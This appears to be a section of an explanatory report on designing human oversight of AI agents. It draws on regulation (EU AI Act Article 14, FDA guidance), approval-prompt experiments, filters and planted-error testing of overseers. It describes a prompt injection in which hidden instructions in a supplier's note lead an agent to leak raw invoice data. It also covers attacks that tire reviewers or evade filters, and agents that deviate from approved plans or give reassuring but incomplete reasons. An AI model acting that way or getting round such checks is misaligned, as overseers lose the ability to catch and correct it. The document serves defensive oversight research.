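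An agent's stated reason can still give the user good grounds to stop it, for example if it writes that it is skipping a failed safety test. A reassuring reason is much weaker grounds for approval, because the agent may have left out the step that matters or made a mistake it didn't recognise. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent could honestly have given "Cancelling your job" as its reason, but the user needed to see whose job it was to catch the mistake.

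## How should human oversight of AI agents be designed?

Laws on human oversight generally require that someone be able to understand an AI system and stop it. They contain much less about whether that person will notice when the system is wrong. One European rule and one American rule rest on assumptions that can be partly tested against evidence from plants, hospitals and cockpits.

### What the rules require

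Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes changes up to 27 July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use the system must make sure overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to the online guide *EU AI Act Human Oversight*.

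None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, postponing Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. A coding agent is probably not high-risk in ordinary use, so for most agents Article 14 is a model to follow rather than a legal duty.

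In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's final, non-binding guidance on that exemption. The version issued on 29 January lists four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information such as test results and guidelines, and it must support the clinician's judgement without replacing it. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Warnings about drug interactions, which clinicians often override, can qualify for the exemption.

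Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future heart risk from weight, smoking and test results, but does regulate the same software if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

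### Which assumptions does the evidence support?

FDA is on firm ground about urgent decisions, as the few seconds that pilots have to follow a collision command show.

There is also good evidence that people will override an automated system when they have their own view of the case. Intensive-care doctors who had already chosen a dose stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming that "there is no evidence that it actually works".

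Much less evidence supports the idea that people can resist automation bias by staying aware of it. Developers who knew of incidents involving agents reported approving more actions without close review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect no automatic check revealed. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects, though they readily noticed failures visible on screen. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. People who already feel alert may see no reason to check more carefully.

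Clinicians who can review the basis of advice may still miss its errors, as they did with the heatmaps in the University of Michigan experiment. FDA also recommends that developers put the most relevant information first and point out missing or unexpected patient data, which a clinician can check against the chart. These recommendations are more useful than the condition that clinicians be able to review the basis. But FDA says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases, and neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance sets a minimum hit rate.

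### Seven design choices

In the table, a design is "well supported" if at least one experiment found that it stopped more wrong actions than an alternative. It is "plausible" if field records or related experiments suggest that it works, and "untested" if it is supported mainly by argument.

| Design choice | Support | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for fewer, larger decisions | Plausible | That people catch more errors this way |
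| Show evidence the person can check | Well supported | That it still works when errors are rare |
| Filter routine actions automatically | Well supported | That people then review the rest more carefully |
| Make actions reversible where time is short | Untested | That people notice errors in time to undo them |
| Allow partial override | Plausible | That fewer people switch agents off |
| Log overrides and make them expire | Plausible | How often expiry causes new problems |
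| Keep operators in practice | Plausible | How much practice is enough |

### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, and clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit. But in Yan's experiment with an AI assistant, reviewing fewer actions didn't help people catch more overreaches.

Too many prompts may also be a security risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

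Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied where to place the checks. They watched eight people supervise agents and saw a common pattern, in which people reviewed the result, found the error, corrected it and redid everything that came after it. A late check leaves more to redo, but frequent checks waste time when nothing is wrong. A simplified version of this trade-off puts the best number of steps between checks at

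m = √(2k / qr)

where k is the time a check takes, q is the chance that a step is wrong, and r is the time needed to redo a step. If a check takes 20 seconds, redoing a step takes 30 seconds and 2% of steps are wrong, the person should check about every eight steps. If the agent improves until only 0.5% of steps are wrong, every 16 steps is enough. The formula assumes that each check finds the error and that redoing the steps repairs the damage. It is therefore no guide to actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, which need a check beforehand.

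In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred the checks placed by Zhou and colleagues' model to a single check at the end, and the model's checks cut task time by 13.5%. This is good evidence that one check at the end can be too few. However, the experiment didn't compare the model with a prompt before every action, and the time saved isn't evidence that people caught more errors.

An agent may also not follow the plan it presents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent should therefore have to ask again before it departs from an approved plan.

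### Evidence the person can check

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much evidence an approval prompt should show. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks harmless, so nobody could tell from this request alone that it breaks the user's rule.

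Each of 80 volunteers used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the display showed | Bad requests refused (H) | Good requests refused (F) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
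| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Linking those facts to a statement of the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two displays could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either display.

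People were better at telling bad requests from good ones with the fullest display than with the simplest (d' rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), but they were also more inclined to refuse requests in general. If the same rates held when only 1% of requests were bad, the fullest display would stop about 31 more bad requests of every 10,000 requests, but also about 580 more good ones. That trade would be worthwhile if a bad request did at least 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal, not counting the extra 17 seconds per request.

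The volunteers always saw a correct statement of the consequence, which came from a record of what the agent had done, not from the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice an incorrect statement. For a few important requests, a designer could also have people decide before they see the agent's proposal, though this is too slow for routine requests.

### Filters and undo

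The case for automatic filters is stronger. Anthropic's check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. Hossain and colleagues built a filter that tracks where the contents of each file came from. With the filter, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52, and still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The agents used small, old models, but the filter works from records of their actions and doesn't need a language model.

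Filters can treat different risks differently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks. Anthropic's check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

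When nobody has time to review an action, the ability to undo it is probably more useful than an explanation. An agent can issue several commands in the five seconds a pilot has to review one. In the loss formula, an undo reduces the loss from a missed error, so the outcome depends less on a quick override. An agent could move files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or delay each email by ten minutes. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and people often miss defects that the screen doesn't show. An undo also can't make a secret private again after someone has read it.

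### Partial, temporary overrides

People who can't correct one part of a system may abandon all of it. The plant operator with the broken fan belt could override a single response, so he didn't have to abandon the whole system. But the Las Vegas courthouse staff gave up their whole optimiser despite having narrower options, so offering a partial override isn't always enough. For an agent, a partial override would mean forbidding one tool or folder while the rest of the task continues.

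Partial overrides also accumulate, as happened with refinery operators' clamped limits and the forgotten damper. Permission rules can instead leave an agent with too much freedom. Many Claude Code users let the agent run some commands without asking, and a rule written for one afternoon's work could stay in force for years. The log should record who made each exception, why, and when it ends. An agent's screen could also show every active exception, as Clark and Renz propose for buildings.

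It is safe to let an agent's permission expire, because the agent then has to ask again. But a person should confirm before a prohibition expires, since the agent would regain a power that someone took away for a reason.

### Keeping people in practice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills that overseers need. They recommend rotating people, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding friction at important moments. Their position paper doesn't test these remedies. The more direct evidence of skill loss comes from the students who lost much of their skill at running a distillation column after two weeks of automatic control.

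A developer could keep in practice by doing some tasks by hand, or by looking for the fault in a recording of an agent's past failure. Looking for faults is closer to what an overseer needs to be good at, but nobody knows how often people would have to practice it.

### How to measure an overseer

An organisation can test whether its overseers catch errors by planting some in the agent's requests. If it changes only the text of a request, as in Anthropic's study, approving the request does no harm. The errors should come from real failures, including subtle ones, and appear at random times. Any explanation should be the one the agent would have given, because one written for the test might reveal the error.

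Planted errors measure only the hit rate. A second person has to check a sample of the ordinary requests that the overseer refused or approved to measure the false override rate.

Estimating the hit rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 planted errors, which ten people who each see two a day would supply in a week. To learn whether attention fades, the organisation needs about 90 planted errors for each period it wants to compare, such as the first and third hours of a session. It should also record the time of day, since someone who starts reviewing at 5 p.m. may be tired from the first prompt.

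To test an explanation, the organisation can show it in a random half of sessions. It would need about 80 planted errors in each half to detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share that operators catch, or more if a few people supply most of the data.

An organisation can't take a safe session length directly from research. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 papers on the decline of vigilance but only four studies of it in real work. One found that radar operators' vigilance declined after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft. Another mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators.

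### Airport screening as a precedent

Many airports already test their staff this way. Security officers who check X-ray images of bags see real bombs and guns so rarely that they would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a solution in which the machine inserts a stored image of a threat into the picture of a passenger's bag. The system records the officer's response and calculates the share of these threats that the officer finds. At many airports, an EU regulation requires officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they screen again.

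Officers found 88% of the projected threat images at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Trained people who get regular feedback can evidently do this work well. These figures don't show that the projected images cause this performance, because the studies didn't include officers who never saw them. Officers probably miss a larger share of real threats, since these are rarer and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

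The hit rate also doesn't count false alarms, so an officer who flagged every bag would score 100%. A flagged bag typically goes for an explosives test and a hand search, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

Planted errors must also look real. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged about 34% unrealistic. Some had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Officers may learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats. Similarly, people reviewing an agent's commands would recognize a planted one if it mentioned a folder the agent had never used.

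### Reviewing 1,000 actions or 40

Suppose a company wants to know whether one person should review everything an agent does or only the actions a filter selects. All the numbers here are invented.

- The agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong.
- The filter selects 40 actions, including 8 of the wrong ones. The other 960 run without review, including 2 wrong ones.
- A person who reviews all 1,000 spends 5 seconds on each, catches 20% of the wrong actions and refuses 1% of the right ones.
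- A person who reviews only the 40 spends a minute on each, catches 70% of the wrong ones and refuses 10% of the right ones.
- A miss costs 50 and a false override costs 1. Stopping a wrong action prevents all its harm, and the reviewer's time costs nothing.

| | Person reviews all 1,000 | Person reviews the 40 | Filter blocks all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 2 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Wrong actions the filter missed | n/a | 2 | 2 |
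| Wrong actions the person missed | 8 | 2.4 | n/a |
| Right actions stopped | 9.9 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Review time | 83 minutes | 40 minutes | none |
| Loss | 410 | 223 | 132 |

If the person becomes more careful when using the filter, they stop nearly three times as many errors in half the time, even though they never see two of the errors. Nobody has shown that people do become more careful. If the person still caught only 20% of the errors among the 40 actions, they would stop 1.6 errors, fewer than by reviewing everything. They would have to catch more than 25% for the filter to increase the number stopped.

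In this example the company would do better still by letting the filter block all 40 actions. The person allows 28.8 right actions but also 2.4 wrong ones, so the person's review is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 12 times as bad as a false override. If misses are worse than that, the company could make refusal the default, so that an action goes ahead only when the person has seen evidence that it is safe.

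The company also needs to know what the filter misses. A person could check 20 of the other 960 actions at random each day, but if only two of those 960 are errors, even a perfect reviewer would find one about every 24 days. The company would learn much sooner by planting errors among the actions before they reach the filter.

### Objections

Agents differ from refineries and aircraft. A distillation column has a target purity, so engineers can often tell afterwards whether an override was right, but in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, users' idea of a correct result changed while the agent was working. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also reports that most research on AI oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. These are good reasons not to expect people who supervise agents to match the 88% seen at an airport. They are weaker objections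 to the design choices, which depend mostly on how much time and attention people have.

Filters also fail, in ways that a person relying on them can't see. Hossain and colleagues' filter detected 95% of violations that were evident from a single action, but 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. Detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell to 75% against attacks designed to evade the filter and to 64% when the record of the agent's actions was incomplete. Strengthening a filter can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check, Anthropic strengthened it. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

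The decisions that a user would want to check are harder still to select, and many of them aren't dangerous. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models records of 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.52 at identifying the decision the user objected to, where 1 would be perfect. A filter that works well for destructive commands may therefore work poorly for choosing which design choices to show the user. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

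Fewer prompts may also weaken responsibility. Someone who is asked to approve only 40 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions may stop feeling answerable for the other 960. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight already falls almost entirely on users, and they want developers and deploying organisations to share it. Nobody seems to have measured how the number of prompts affects people's sense of responsibility. Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which is slight evidence against the worry.

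A company that uses a filter should name someone to set its rules, check the results of the planted-error tests and answer for the errors it misses. Otherwise, the person who reviews the 40 requests will probably be blamed for errors that never appeared on the screen. Having someone approve 1,000 actions a day doesn't make that person responsible in any useful sense if eight of the ten errors get through.
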